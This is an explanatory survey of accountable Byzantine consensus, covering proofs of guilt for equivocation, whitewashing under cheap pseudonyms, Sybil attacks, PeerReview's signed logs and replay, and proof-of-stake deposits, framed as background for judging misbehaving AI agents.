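# Accountable Byzantine consensus: proving who broke an agreement, and whether that deters or excludes misbehaving AI agents

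## Agreement among participants who may lie

Byzantine agreement is the problem of getting a group of computers to settle on one decision when some of them may send false or contradictory messages. It first came up in the design of fault-tolerant systems, where several processors must agree on a clock time or a sensor reading. It now underlies many blockchains, whose operators must agree on the order of transactions. Known solutions work only if the share of misbehaving computers stays below a threshold, usually one third. Otherwise, the shared record can split into two versions that both look final. Accountable protocols cannot rule out such a split, but they guarantee that it leaves signed evidence of who caused it. Whether that evidence would help against misbehaving AI agents (language models that act through tools over many steps with little supervision) depends on what it proves and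 what anyone can do with it.

### Generals and signatures

Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980), in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, gave what may be the first precise statement of the problem. Each processor starts with a private value, such as its clock reading, and communicates only through two-party messages. Faulty processors may lie, and may tell different processors different things. At the end, every nonfaulty processor must hold the same list of values, one per processor, and the entry for each nonfaulty processor must be its true value. The entry for a faulty processor can be anything, as long as all nonfaulty processors have the same entry. Pease and colleagues also remark that the algorithm need not reveal which processors are faulty, which accountable protocols do require.

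Pease and colleagues proved that, with ordinary messages, *n* processors can reach agreement despite *m* faulty ones if and only if *n* is at least 3*m* + 1. Tolerating one liar therefore requires at least four processors. Until then, people had generally assumed that three were enough, according to a retrospective note on the paper.

Two years later, *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) retold the problem as a story about an army. A commanding general sends an order to his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. Lamport recalled in a note that he wrote the paper mainly to give the problem its new name. The name survives in the term "Byzantine fault", which covers any departure from the protocol, including lying and telling different things to different participants.

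Three generals are too few to guarantee agreement if one of them may lie. Suppose the commander tells Lieutenant 1 to attack, and Lieutenant 2 reports having heard "retreat". Either Lieutenant 2 is lying or the commander gave two different orders. Lieutenant 1 receives the same messages in both cases, so he can't tell which is true. He must obey a loyal commander, so he attacks in both. If the commander did give different orders, Lieutenant 2 reasons the same way and retreats, and the two loyal lieutenants disagree. Lamport and colleagues warn readers to distrust such informal arguments because they have seen equally plausible "proofs" of false results, but the 1980 paper contains a rigorous version.

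Lamport and colleagues showed that loyal generals can agree despite any number of traitors if they use digital signatures. A signature is a piece of data that only the holder of a secret key can attach to a message and that anyone can check; if somebody alters the message, the check fails. The lieutenants can therefore forward the commander's signed orders to each other. If he sends "attack" to one and "retreat" to the other, each ends up with both signed orders and knows he is the traitor, because nobody else could have signed them. Since both lieutenants hold the same set of orders, they take the same action if they use the same fixed rule to choose among them.

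What the commander did is now called equivocation, which means signing two statements when the protocol allows a participant to sign at most one of them. The two orders the lieutenants hold are an early example of a proof of guilt, a set of signed messages that no participant following the protocol could have produced.

### When silence proves nothing

The result for signed messages assumes that a general can tell when a message is absent. On a real network he often cannot, because until a slow message arrives, it looks the same as one that was never sent. Dwork, Lynch and Stockmeyer (1988) modelled this situation in *Consensus in the Presence of Partial Synchrony*. Under partial synchrony, messages may be late or go missing until some moment that no participant can identify. After that, they arrive within a known time limit, which has to hold only long enough for the protocol to finish.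 In another version of the model, the limit always holds but nobody knows what it is.

Dwork and colleagues also separated two guarantees of a protocol. Safety means that no two honest participants, those that follow the protocol, decide differently. Liveness means that the group keeps making decisions. They require safety however badly the network behaves, and liveness only once it has settled. DISC (2007), the distributed-computing conference, cited this division when their paper won the Dijkstra Prize. Safety has to be unconditional because any disagreement would happen at some definite moment, and the network could always settle just after it.

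A group that tolerates delay can survive fewer faults. For ten participants running deterministic protocols, the limits that Dwork and colleagues prove or collect are as follows.

| Largest number of faults ten participants can tolerate | Delays have a known bound | Partial synchrony | Delays never have a bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants that crash | any number | 4 | 0 |
| Participants that lie, with signatures | any number | 3 | 0 |
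| Participants that lie, without signatures | 3 | 3 | 0 |

The row for lying with signatures is unusual because signatures allow agreement despite any number of liars when participants can recognise silence, but they do not raise the limit under partial synchrony.

To see why, suppose a protocol lets ten participants agree even if any four of them lie, and split the participants into a left group of three, a middle group of four and a right group of three. In one run, everyone starts with value A and the right group has crashed. The protocol must tolerate this, so the left and middle groups decide without the right group. They must decide A, because the right group might only be slow, in which case all ten participants are honest and started with A. In another run, everyone starts with B and the left group has crashed, so the middle and right groups decide B.

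Now suppose the left starts with A and the right with B, and messages between them are very slow. The middle four lie by behaving towards the left as they did when everyone wanted A, and towards the right as they did when everyone wanted B. Each side sees exactly what it saw when the other was dead, so the left decides A and the right decides B. The liars don't have to forge anything because they sign with their own keys, and the honest messages that would expose them are still in transit.

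### Ten participants, three faults

Ten participants can tolerate at most three liars, their fault threshold, and a decision requires a quorum of seven votes. If a decision required eight votes, three liars could block every decision by staying silent, since only seven honest participants would remain. If it required six, two quorums might share only two members (6 + 6 − 10 = 2), and both could be liars voting twice.

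If quorums have seven members instead, any two must share at least four of the ten participants, because 7 + 7 − 10 = 4. At most three of those four can be liars, so at least one is honest. An honest participant votes only once in a round, so two different values cannot both collect seven votes in the same round. Counting the honest votes gives the same result. Even if three liars back both values, each value still needs four honest votes, or eight in total, and only seven participants are honest. In general, with *n* participants and a threshold of *t*, any two quorums of *n* − *t* share at least *n* − 2*t* members. Pease and colleagues used a similar overlap count in their 1980 proof.

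*Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance* (Castro and Liskov, 1999) presented an algorithm for everyday use, arguing that earlier ones either assumed a synchronous system or ran too slowly. Protocols in this family proceed in numbered rounds, which some papers call views. One participant proposes a value and the others vote on it. If the vote fails, another round begins, usually with a different proposer. Participants sign their votes, and a set of votes large enough to make a decision final (seven in the example) is called a quorum certificate. Anyone who holds one can check the decision without having watched the voting.

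Accountability depends heavily on how a protocol stores those votes. *BFT Protocol Forensics* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2021) uses certificates that combine many signatures into one but keep a list of the signers. A protocol that switches to the more compact threshold signature can remain safe below its fault threshold, as *SoK*, a survey of the blockchain protocol Tendermint (Taheri-Boshrooyeh and Hassanzadeh-Nazarabadi, 2026), explains, but the signature shows only that enough participants signed, not which ones.

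The example is simpler than real protocols such as Tendermint, which has two voting steps in each round and weights votes by the money participants have locked up. The example gives each participant one vote and includes only the voting step that makes a decision final.

### A fork in one round

Suppose now that four of the ten participants are liars. Civit, Collins and colleagues point out in *Scalable Accountable Byzantine Agreement and Beyond* that no protocol with threshold *t* can guarantee agreement on a network with unbounded delays once the number of faulty participants reaches *n* − 2*t*. With ten participants and a threshold of three, that number is four. With a threshold of two and quorums of eight, splitting the record would take six liars, but three silent participants could stop all decisions. With quorums of seven, it takes four participants to do either.

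The participants are numbered 1 to 10. A network failure has separated honest participants 1, 2 and 3 from honest participants 8, 9 and 10. Participants 4, 5, 6 and 7 are the liars, and they can reach both sides. In round 1, it is participant 4's turn to propose.

Participant 4 sends value A to the left and value B to the right. Each honest participant receives one valid proposal and votes for it. Each of the four liars sends a signed vote for A to the left and a signed vote for B to the right. Participant 1 receives seven votes for A, from participants 1 to 7, and treats A as final. Participant 8 receives seven votes for B, from participants 4 to 10, and treats B as final. The honest participants have followed every rule, and they cannot tell that anything is wrong until the network recovers. They now hold conflicting final records, a state called a fork.

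When the connection comes back, participants 1 and 8 compare certificates. Participants 1 to 7 signed one and participants 4 to 10 signed the other, so 4, 5, 6 and 7 signed both. The overlap that keeps the group safe from three liars therefore also identifies the four who broke the agreement. Each of the four signed votes for two different values in the same round, and the protocol allows only one vote per round. An outsider can confirm this from the public keys and those eight votes, without trusting participant 1 or 8. The proof holds however many of the ten are honest, a property that Sheng and colleagues include in their definition of proof.

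Four is only the guaranteed minimum, so some liars may go undetected. With five liars, two honest participants on the left and three on the right, all five liars could vote for A while only four of them also voted for B. Both certificates would be complete, and the fifth liar's single vote would look like an honest one.

A wider gap is that the evidence covers only what participants sign. If participants 4 to 7 stop voting, the other six cannot form a quorum, and the group halts without producing any contradictory signatures. Civit and colleagues note that on a network with no limit on delay, a participant that withholds messages is indistinguishable from one with a slow connection. Evidence is also missing when everyone accepts a false value. If all ten participants record the same wrong temperature, they have not forked, so their signatures do not conflict. As Lamport and colleagues said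 of faulty sensors, agreement ensures that all processors use the same input, but that input may still be meaningless.

The example is also easy because both votes fall in one round. If the liars had signed A in round 1 and B in round 2, the certificates alone would not prove that they broke the rules, because honest participants may sometimes have good reason to change their vote between rounds.

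Even if the four convictions stand, participants 1, 2 and 3 still have A in their records, participants 8, 9 and 10 have B, and both sides may have acted on what they believed was final. Can anybody punish the four, who may have nothing that can be seized unless the group took deposits from them beforehand? Can the remaining six keep them out if a culprit can return under a new name? Can the honest participants reconcile the two records when each side holds a certificate that the rules require it to trust?

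## Cheap names and the limits of exclusion, 2001 to 2006

Suppose the six honest participants agree to ignore anything that participants 4, 5, 6 and 7 sign from now on. The proofs of guilt identify four cryptographic keys, and anyone can make a new key in a moment. If the group admits newcomers freely, the culprits can apply again with new keys, and nobody can tell them from innocent newcomers. Researchers call this way of escaping a bad record whitewashing.

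The problem was familiar from online communities. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) retells a newspaper report about a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. When the group found her out, she moved to others, including one for survivors of sexual abuse, which banned her too. She then joined another group and claimed to be dying of AIDS. The bans didn't stop her because she could take a new name for free.

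### Why newcomers pay dues

Friedman and Resnick modeled the problem as a repeated game. In every period, the players meet in random pairs, and each cooperates or defects. Two cooperators get 1 point each and two defectors get nothing. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 2, and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can look up the full history of any name. At the end of each period, a fraction α of the players leaves and the same number of newcomers arrives.

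If players cannot change their names, a mild rule keeps everyone honest. Each player cooperates with everybody except those who broke the rule in the previous period. A player who cheats gains 1 point now but loses 2 points in the next period, so cheating brings no average gain as long as the player has at least an even chance of still being in the game.

This rule fails when names are free, because a player can cheat, take a new name and receive the cooperation offered to newcomers. A much harsher rule would still work in theory. If everyone defects forever after anyone defects once, a new name is useless because nobody cooperates anymore. But then a single defection, whether malicious or accidental, ends cooperation permanently. Friedman and Resnick therefore assume that every player occasionally makes a mistake, and ask how much cooperation can survive.

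Their answer is a convention called "paying your dues". A newcomer who meets a veteran cooperates, but the veteran sometimes defects. Veterans with clean records cooperate with one another. If a tenth of the players leave each period and mistakes are rare, veterans in a large population have to defect in about 58% of their meetings with newcomers. A player who cheats and returns under a new name then loses about 1.11 points on average, partly because veterans defect against them and partly because they can no longer defect against newcomers. The cheat has a 90% chance of still being in the game to take this loss, so the expected loss just cancels the 1 point gained by cheating.

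Honest newcomers face the same dues. Those who stay recover some of the loss by collecting dues later, but anyone who leaves after one period recovers nothing. With a turnover rate of α, the average payoff per period falls from 1 to 1 − α/(2 − α). The community loses about 0.5% of what full cooperation would yield at 1% turnover, 5% at 10%, and 11% at 20%.

Friedman and Resnick also proved that no other equilibrium does substantially better, provided that turnover is below 30% and the population is large relative to the error rate. Veterans must expect to earn enough more than newcomers that starting over under a new name is unattractive. The least wasteful way to create that gap is for veterans to take from newcomers, because part of what the newcomer loses goes to the veteran. If newcomers instead had to play for low stakes until they had built a reputation, nobody would receive what they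 gave up. Waiving these dues after any period without a defection would make little difference, because in a large population somebody defects by mistake in almost every period.

### The price at which cheating stops paying

The same comparison gives a break-even price for a new name. Suppose a participant's good record is worth 5 a period, cheating once would gain them 20, and they value income one period ahead at 0.9 of income today. This discount factor can reflect impatience or, as in Friedman and Resnick's game, a 10% chance of leaving before the next period.

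If the participant can never get another name, it loses 4.5 in the first period after exclusion, 4.05 in the second, and so on, for a total of 45. That is more than 20, so the participant is better off not cheating. If new names are free and newcomers get full trust, the participant loses nothing by being excluded and can cheat again under a new name.

Now suppose the cheat must buy a new name to return in the next period. Cheating is no longer profitable once the price times the discount factor of 0.9 equals the gain of 20, which happens at a price of about 22.2. In general, the break-even price is the gain from cheating divided by the discount factor. With Friedman and Resnick's gain of 1 point and the same discount factor, it is about 1.11, the same amount their cheat gives up by starting again.

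The price can be lower if newcomers must also wait through some periods in which they can neither earn anything nor cheat.

| Waiting time for newcomers | Break-even price of a new name |
|---|---|
| None | 22.2 |
| 2 periods | 12.7 |
| 4 periods | 5.0 |
| 6 periods | 0 |

Charging for new names can deter only some cheating. Even without a waiting time, a place in the group is worth only 50 to this participant on the day of return (5 divided by 1 − 0.9). If a new name costs more than that, the cheat stays away and loses 45, the same as under permanent exclusion. A participant who can gain 60 by cheating will therefore cheat whatever a new name costs. A fork in a payment record could be worth that much, since the culprits may be able to spend the same money once on each side.

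To deter such a participant, the group must be able to seize something beyond the value of future membership. Friedman and Resnick mention in a footnote that each new name could come with a bond, which the holder forfeits if a central authority finds misbehaviour. They saw the need for a central authority as a drawback because people on the internet often distrusted such authorities. Slashing, the later practice of confiscating deposits on proof of guilt, replaces the authority's judgement with signed evidence.

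### Free riders who come back

Designers of peer-to-peer file-sharing networks worried most about users who download files without sharing any, a much milder misbehaviour than forging a record. These networks rely on users' own computers to supply the files. Adar and Huberman's *Free Riding on Gnutella* (2000) sampled one such network for 24 hours and found that nearly 70% of users shared no files. The top 1% of sharing computers returned nearly half of all responses.

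*Free-riding and whitewashing in peer-to-peer systems* (Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2004) models when a peer-to-peer network can survive. Each user has a fixed, private level of generosity and contributes only if it at least equals the current cost of contributing. That cost is the inverse of the share of users who contribute, so it is 1 if everyone contributes and 2 if only half do (Feldman and Chuang, *Overcoming Free-Riding Behavior in Peer-to-Peer Systems*, 2005).

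If generosity is spread evenly between 0 and 3 and everyone contributes at first, the burden of contributing is 1, so the third of users whose generosity is below 1 stop. The burden then rises to 1.5, which leaves half of the users contributing. When it reaches 2, only a third contribute, and when it reaches 3, nobody does. If generosity is spread between 0 and 5 instead, the decline stops with about 72% still contributing. Feldman and Chuang report that, in general, the system collapses below a certain level of generosity, and above that level extra generosity raises contributions by less and less.

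A network below that level needs some kind of penalty. Feldman, Papadimitriou and colleagues considered excluding the least generous users or, more realistically, giving free riders worse service. Whitewashers escape worse service by rejoining, so the network has to penalize everyone who joins. In the 2006 journal version, Stoica, Feldman and colleagues found that this works in many scenarios and does serious damage only when turnover is high. Friedman and Resnick's formula also implies that the harm rises with turnover, though their players calculate every move, while Feldman's users have fixed dispositions. Both results come from models, so they don't show how large the harm was on Gnutella.

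A third approach models how successful strategies spread through a population. Tit-for-tat cooperates at a first meeting and then copies the other player's last move, so a player who takes a new identity before each meeting can exploit it every time. In Feldman and Chuang's *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms* (2005), tit-for-tat survives these "whitewashers" only if a new identity costs enough. Players can protect themselves by trusting strangers less, but that lowers everyone's welfare.

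### One party with four names

A whitewasher uses one name after another, while in a Sybil attack one party poses as many participants at the same time. The term comes from Douceur, who argued in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that large networks cannot prevent this without a central authority to vouch for identities. His model favors the defenders by assuming that every message reaches everyone within a known time. The attack is still hard to prevent because participants see only names and have to work out which ones belong to different parties.

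A group can test whether names belong to different parties by setting a task that one party could not do for several names at once. Douceur considers requiring each name to reply within a short interval, store a large amount of data that cannot be compressed, or solve a computational puzzle within a time limit. But a party with eight times the resources of the weakest participant the group wants to admit can pass as eight participants. The group must also test all names simultaneously, or a party can reuse the same computer to pass under one name after another. Storage is a partial exception because the group can keep asking for pieces of the data, but the test then uses up most of the storage that members were supposed to contribute.

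Existing members could vouch for new ones instead. But if ten members are enough to admit a name, ten colluding names can admit any number of false ones. Honest members can be fooled too, unless they all run their tests at the same time. With 100 honest members, a party with the minimum resources could approach them ten at a time, under a different name each time, and get ten names admitted.

This undermines the assumption behind the threshold for the group of ten. Tolerating three faults sounds safe if a fourth liar would have to be another person or company willing to join in. But one party with four names can play participants 4, 5, 6 and 7 and fork the record without any conspiracy. It doesn't need to take places from honest participants either. Seven honest participants can tolerate an outsider who registers three names, but a fourth makes eleven names in all, and the threshold for eleven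 is still three. More generally, according to Douceur, a system that tolerates a fraction φ of faulty names tolerates only a fraction φ/*g* of faulty parties if each can hold *g* names.

The fork would still produce valid proofs of guilt against all four names, but the proofs would not show whether one party or four held the keys. A single party that held all four could return with four new names.

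Douceur calls his short proofs nearly trivial, but his claim that large networks cannot meet the conditions for safety is more debatable. Those conditions include nearly equal resources for everyone and simultaneous testing across the whole system. A test can be useful even when they fail. Someone who passes it one name at a time can collect any number of names, but must do the work again for each one. That may be enough to make whitewashing unprofitable, although it won't stop an attacker who is willing to do the work for four names.

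### What honest newcomers pay

An authority that gives each person one name would deal with both attacks. Friedman and Resnick propose "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers, which an intermediary issues once per person for a given community, such as a set of support groups. The scheme uses a blind signature, which they explain with an envelope and carbon paper. The applicant writes a new pseudonym on a letter, seals it in the envelope with the carbon paper and signs the outside. The intermediary checks that this person has not applied before, then signs the unopened envelope. The carbon paper copies the intermediary's signature onto the letter. The applicant then has a certified pseudonym that even the intermediary cannot link to a person, except perhaps by noticing when it first appears.

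With these identifiers, the mild rule of punishing only recent cheats works again, and newcomers owe no dues. But they must prove who they are to the intermediary, and anyone who cannot is left with an ordinary name that everybody distrusts. A cheat may borrow other people's identities to obtain extra names, though Friedman and Resnick expect most people to be reluctant to lend them. Ford and Strauss suggested in 2008 that organisers could hand out one pseudonym per person at gatherings, which newcomers would have to attend in person.

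Entry fees require no proof of identity, and each extra name costs another fee. They also waste less than dues, because somebody receives the money. But a fee that deters one person may keep another out. In the worked case, an honest newcomer with a 70% chance of staying from one period to the next expects to earn about 16.7 in total, and so will not pay 22.2 to join. Differences in wealth make this worse. In Friedman and Resnick's example, turnover is 10% and money matters a hundred times less to rich players than to poor ones. The fee would have to be about 111 to stop the rich from cheating and paying to rejoin, but a lifetime of full cooperation is worth only 10 to the poor. Sharing the fees among existing members would repay those who stay long enough, but it would also give people a reason to stay after they had lost interest.

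Probation needs neither an authority nor money, so even the poorest newcomer can join, but nobody receives the earnings that newcomers give up. In the worked case, an honest newcomer gives up about 23.4 by waiting six periods, slightly more than the fee that would have the same effect. Probation is also a weak defence against Sybil attacks, because one party can serve it under any number of names at once.

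Feldman, Lai and colleagues, in *Robust Incentive Techniques for Peer-to-Peer Networks* (2004), suggest treating each stranger according to how recent strangers have behaved. Honest newcomers are then treated well while there are few whitewashers, and worse as more whitewashers arrive.

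## Signed logs that expose faulty machines, 2007 to 2009

A double vote is easy to judge because the rule against it is simple, but in most programs, whether a message is allowed depends on everything that has happened before. Suppose machine B has 10 units of storage to lend. Machine A requests 5 units, machine C requests 8, and B grants both requests. Each grant looks valid on its own, and only someone who sees both can tell that B has lent out 13 units.

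*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) uses a similar example to introduce a general way of catching such faults after the fact. The system, also called PeerReview, adds signed logs to an existing program and has other machines check each log against a copy of the program. It is designed for networks whose machines belong to different owners, and it treats misbehavior the same way whether the cause is a bug, a break-in or the wishes of the machine's owner.

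### A log its owner cannot rewrite

Every machine logs the messages it sends and receives, in order. Entry *k* has a sequence number *s*ₖ, a type *t*ₖ (such as "sent" or "received"), its content *c*ₖ and a hash *h*ₖ. A hash function H turns any data into a short fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find two pieces of data with the same one. PeerReview computes each hash from the entry and the hash before it:

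*h*ₖ = H(*h*ₖ₋₁ ‖ *s*ₖ ‖ *t*ₖ ‖ H(*c*ₖ))

The sign ‖ means that the pieces are joined end to end. If B alters an old entry, every later hash changes too.

B could still rewrite the whole log and recompute all the hashes, so B must attach a signed copy of the latest sequence number and hash to every message it sends. This signed pair, called an authenticator, commits B to that entry and everything before it. If B later produces a log that does not lead to the same hash, anyone holding the authenticator can prove B tampered with the log.

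When A receives B's grant, A logs it and returns an acknowledgment with its own authenticator. Each can then prove that the other logged its side of the exchange. Neither can invent a message from the other, because the entry for a received message must include the sender's authenticator.

### Witnesses and replay

B might keep two logs, one that leaves out C and one that leaves out A, each showing B behaving properly. PeerReview therefore assigns every machine a set of witnesses, which are other machines that check on it. A and C forward B's authenticators to B's witnesses. From time to time, a witness takes the authenticators with the lowest and highest sequence numbers and asks B for all the log entries in between. If B has kept a single log, those entries form one chain that contains the hashes in all the other authenticators. If B has kept two, no single chain can match what it signed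 for both A and C, so its signatures prove that it forked its log, a form of equivocation that involves conflicting histories rather than conflicting votes.

B's log also contains authenticators from the machines it has exchanged messages with, and B's witnesses forward them to those machines' witnesses. Otherwise, B could shield an accomplice by withholding the accomplice's authenticators.

If the log is intact, the witness checks B's behaviour by starting a reference copy of B's program from a recent snapshot, feeding it the logged inputs and comparing its outputs with those in the log. After lending 5 units to A, the copy makes C wait for its 8 units. B's log shows that B granted C's request immediately, so B did not follow the program. Anyone with a copy of the program can repeat the replay to check the result. The program defines correct behaviour, so nobody has to write down the rules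 separately.

### Exposure and suspicion

B could also refuse to hand over its log. A witness cannot tell a refusal from a slow connection, so it issues a challenge that any honest machine could answer. The challenge may be two of B's authenticators, which prove that B must have the log entries between them, or a message that B has not acknowledged, which an honest B can still accept. Until B gives a valid answer, the honest machines suspect it and can refuse to deal with it.

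Exposure requires proof of guilt, and no later answer can undo it. The difference between exposure and suspicion would matter if participants 4 to 7 in the group of ten stopped voting. If they acknowledged a proposal but logged no vote, replaying their logs would expose them, because the program would have voted. If they never acknowledged the proposal, the others could only suspect them.

Suspicion can also lapse, because machines cannot store their logs forever. Once they discard old entries, perhaps after several months, they may trust a suspect again. The suspect gains little because it has to stay silent until then. Exposure is permanent, since the proof remains valid without the rest of the log.

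PeerReview guarantees accuracy and completeness. Accuracy means that no honest machine ever exposes another honest machine or suspects it forever. Completeness means that if a fault affects an honest machine, directly or through other machines, every honest machine eventually exposes or permanently suspects some faulty machine. Honest machines also come to permanently suspect any machine that never acknowledges a message from an honest one.

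The honest machines may catch a faulty machine that didn't start the trouble. If B passes on the effects of C's misbehaviour and then refuses to show its log, the honest machines may suspect B and never learn about C. But C needs a new accomplice each time. Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel point out in *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection* that a finite number of faulty machines can therefore affect the honest ones only for a finite time.

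Completeness also requires every faulty machine to have at least one honest witness. If all of a machine's witnesses are faulty, they can ignore its misbehavior, but they cannot frame an honest machine because they cannot forge that machine's signature. A witness may also skip its audits to save work, and the replay would not reveal this because it covers the application, not the checking software. *FullReview* (Diarra, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2014) later addressed the problem of selfish participants.

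Earlier detectors gave weaker guarantees. Malkhi and Reiter (1997), in *Unreliable intrusion detection in distributed computations*, showed that a group could reach agreement even if its detectors could report honest machines as faulty, provided the detectors had certain other properties. Such detectors may be enough to keep a group working, but their reports are a poor basis for punishing anyone. Byzantine detectors also tended to depend on the messages of one particular algorithm, and *A Time-Free Byzantine Failure Detector for Dynamic Networks* suggests this is one reason so little work existed on them. Replay, by contrast, works for any program that meets PeerReview's assumptions.

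### The same program and a lasting name

Replay proves guilt only if the program is deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same outputs. Otherwise, an honest machine could give an answer that the reference copy does not reproduce. Programmers can remove many sources of variation by logging the starting value of a random-number generator, the time of each event and the order in which parallel jobs finish. Haeberlen and colleagues had to change 467 lines of the Linux kernel for one application because the file system chose storage locations partly at random. Determinism is harder to achieve when the program is a language model.

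The tests also found several timing bugs in an email program, which its developers confirmed. Such a bug usually appears in either the original run or the replay, but not both, so the outputs differ. The machines' owners had done nothing wrong. An exposure proves that a machine departed from the reference program, but not that anyone intended it to.

PeerReview also assumes that each machine has one key tied to one lasting identifier, since an exposed machine could otherwise come back under a new name. In the peer-to-peer version, a machine's witnesses are the machines with identifiers closest to its own. Someone who could choose identifiers could give a faulty machine witnesses they also controlled, so the design doesn't let machines choose their identifiers.

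### Three applications and the cost of checking

Haeberlen and colleagues added PeerReview to a network file system, a video-streaming system in which viewers pass content to each other, and a peer-to-peer email service called ePOST. In one ePOST test, three faulty machines held all the regular copies of an item and claimed it did not exist. Without PeerReview, every request for the item would have stayed slow because the service had to fetch it from an archive each time. PeerReview let the other machines expose the three after their first false answer, and the service made new copies elsewhere.

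The streaming test had 100 viewers, one of which tried to avoid forwarding video. When this freeloader forwarded nothing, the others exposed it and stopped sending it content. When it forwarded only after a challenge, it still received most of the video in time, but it had to send more data than a cooperative viewer. Neither strategy left it better off than cooperating. Because the researchers had programmed the freeloader, the test does not show how people would respond to the threat of exposure.

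The checking had a measurable price.

| Measurement | Without PeerReview | With PeerReview |
|---|---|---|
| Average time for an empty file-system request | 0.078 ms | 1.624 ms |
| File-server capacity, two witnesses per server | full | about one third |
| Traffic per email machine, five witnesses | 18.0 Kbps | 80.5 Kbps |
| Log growth per email machine | none | 14.4 MB per hour |

Signatures caused most of the delay, which is noticeable on a local network but hardly matters across the internet. Capacity fell to a third because each server also had to replay the work of two others. When requests came in bursts, the servers could postpone the replays until quiet periods and almost reach their normal speed. The email figures come from one day of recorded traffic among 25 users.

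Overhead rises steeply in larger systems, because catching every fault with certainty requires giving each machine as many witnesses as there may be faulty machines. Haeberlen and colleagues estimate that if a tenth of the machines are faulty, the email service could grow to about 130 machines, each with 13 witnesses, on the broadband connections they assumed.

Accepting a tiny risk of missing a fault greatly reduces the number of witnesses each machine needs. If a tenth of all machines are faulty, the chance that ten randomly picked witnesses are all faulty is about one in ten billion. Across 10,000 machines, the chance that even one has only faulty witnesses is about one in a million. Certainty would require 1,000 witnesses per machine. The email service could grow beyond 10,000 machines, according to the same extrapolation, if it accepted this risk and forwarded only a random sample of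 the authenticators.

### Which faults can be proved

In *The Fault Detection Problem* (2009), Haeberlen and Kuznetsov worked out which faults even the best detector could catch if its only evidence is signed messages and there is no limit on delays. They imagine combining all the honest machines' information, then ask whether a given set of suspects could all have followed their programs.

Sometimes the messages alone rule out the suspects' innocence, as with B's two grants. Haeberlen and Kuznetsov call this a commission fault. In an omission fault, only the absence of a message that one of the suspects should have sent rules out their innocence. A detector can handle both kinds of fault, but its suspicion of an omission may end if the missing message arrives late.

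No detector can reliably expose the other two classes of fault. A fault is non-observable if everything the honest machines see is consistent with nobody having broken a rule. It is ambiguous if they can tell that something went wrong, but not that one of the suspects did it. In both classes, the honest machines would see exactly the same thing if the suspects were innocent, so a detector would have to accuse a suspect when one is guilty and none when all are innocent, on identical evidence.

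A fault can be ambiguous or detectable, depending on which machines the honest ones suspect. In one example, machines F and H must each send a number from 1 to 10 to machine D, which adds them and reports the sum to machine K. If K receives 23, at least one of the three is faulty, but K cannot tell whether D is. If all three are suspects, the fault is detectable. Under PeerReview, D would have to show the signed numbers it received. A number above 10 would expose its sender. If neither number was above 10, D must have added wrongly.

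Haeberlen and Kuznetsov also calculated how many messages honest machines must send, in the worst case, for each message of the original program. If at most *f* machines are faulty, detecting commission faults takes *f* + 2 messages. Each message has to reach its recipient and *f* + 1 other machines, so that at least one honest machine sees any two messages that conflict. Detecting omissions takes 3*f* + 4, because each of those *f* + 1 machines must also forward the message to the recipient and get a confirmation.

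| Messages per original message, ten machines | Up to 3 faulty | Up to 6 faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Commission faults | 5 | 8 |
| Omission faults | 13 | 22 |
| Omission faults, if all honest machines must agree on the suspects | about 70 | 81 |

The figure of 70 comes from a rough estimate in the paper, and the other figures come from its proofs. Agreement requires no extra messages for commission faults, because a proof of guilt convinces everyone who receives it. A suspicion, however, may turn out to be groundless after every message, and everyone must then be notified again.

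More messages cannot expose bad behaviour that the program permits. If a storage network allows its users to offer no space, those who offer none have followed the rules. A replay also cannot catch a false sensor reading, because the reading enters the log as an ordinary input.

Detection needs far fewer honest machines than agreement. Four machines are enough to detect faults in up to three of them, but reaching agreement despite three faulty machines takes ten. Haeberlen and colleagues put the number of messages per request at *f*² + 3*f* + 2 for their design and 18*f*² + 9*f* + 2 for Castro and Liskov's protocol, where *f* is the maximum number of faulty machines. When *f* is three, that is 20 messages versus 191. Detection needs fewer machines and messages because it does not guarantee safety. A machine can act on a false answer before anyone checks it. That may be tolerable when the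 system can restore a missing email, but not when a faulty machine has deleted every copy of a file or a cash machine has already paid out.

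## Deposits that double voters lose, 2014 to 2017

PeerReview can prove that a machine broke the rules, but the proof has little effect if the machine's owner can return with a new key. Between 2014 and 2017, designers of digital currencies made returning expensive by requiring participants to deposit money before they could vote. A larger deposit gives a participant's vote more weight, and the deposit is destroyed if the participant is proven to have broken the rules.

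The idea of taking deposits from double voters grew out of attempts to replace Bitcoin's mining. Bitcoin records payments in a chain of blocks, each listing some transactions and pointing to the block before it. Computers called miners compete to add the next block by solving a puzzle that takes a lot of computation, a method called proof of work. Under proof of stake, a proposed replacement, influence depends on how many coins a participant holds. *Permissionless Consensus* (Lewis-Pye and Roughgarden, 2023) treats both methods as defenses against the Sybil attack, because a party gains no influence by splitting its computers or coins among many names.

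### Nothing at stake

In PPCoin, a proof-of-stake currency released in 2012, every coin had a small chance each second of winning the right to create the next block. Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the Ethereum blockchain, described a flaw in this design that lets buyers take back their payments. A buyer pays for goods, waits for a block to record the payment, and collects the goods. The buyer then creates a rival block, with the same parent, that returns the coins to the buyer. If the rival branch outgrows the original, the payment disappears.

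Under proof of work, miners must choose which branch to spend their computing power on, but coins exist on both branches, so their holders can support both without spending anything extra. Suppose the rival branch has a 10% chance of winning and the reward for a block is 1 coin. A holder who backs only the original branch earns 0.9 coins on average, while one who backs both gets 1 coin whichever branch wins. Critics called this the "nothing at stake" problem. Large holders may still resist an attack to protect the value of their coins, but small holders have little reason to because they barely affect the outcome.

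*Slasher* (Buterin, 2014) proposed punishing anyone who backed both branches. This would hardly have worked in PPCoin, because each branch had a separate lottery. Someone with 0.1% of the coins had a 0.1% chance of winning on each branch but only a one-in-a-million chance of winning on both. Anyone who did win both could withhold the second block and still keep 99.9% of the benefit of backing both branches.

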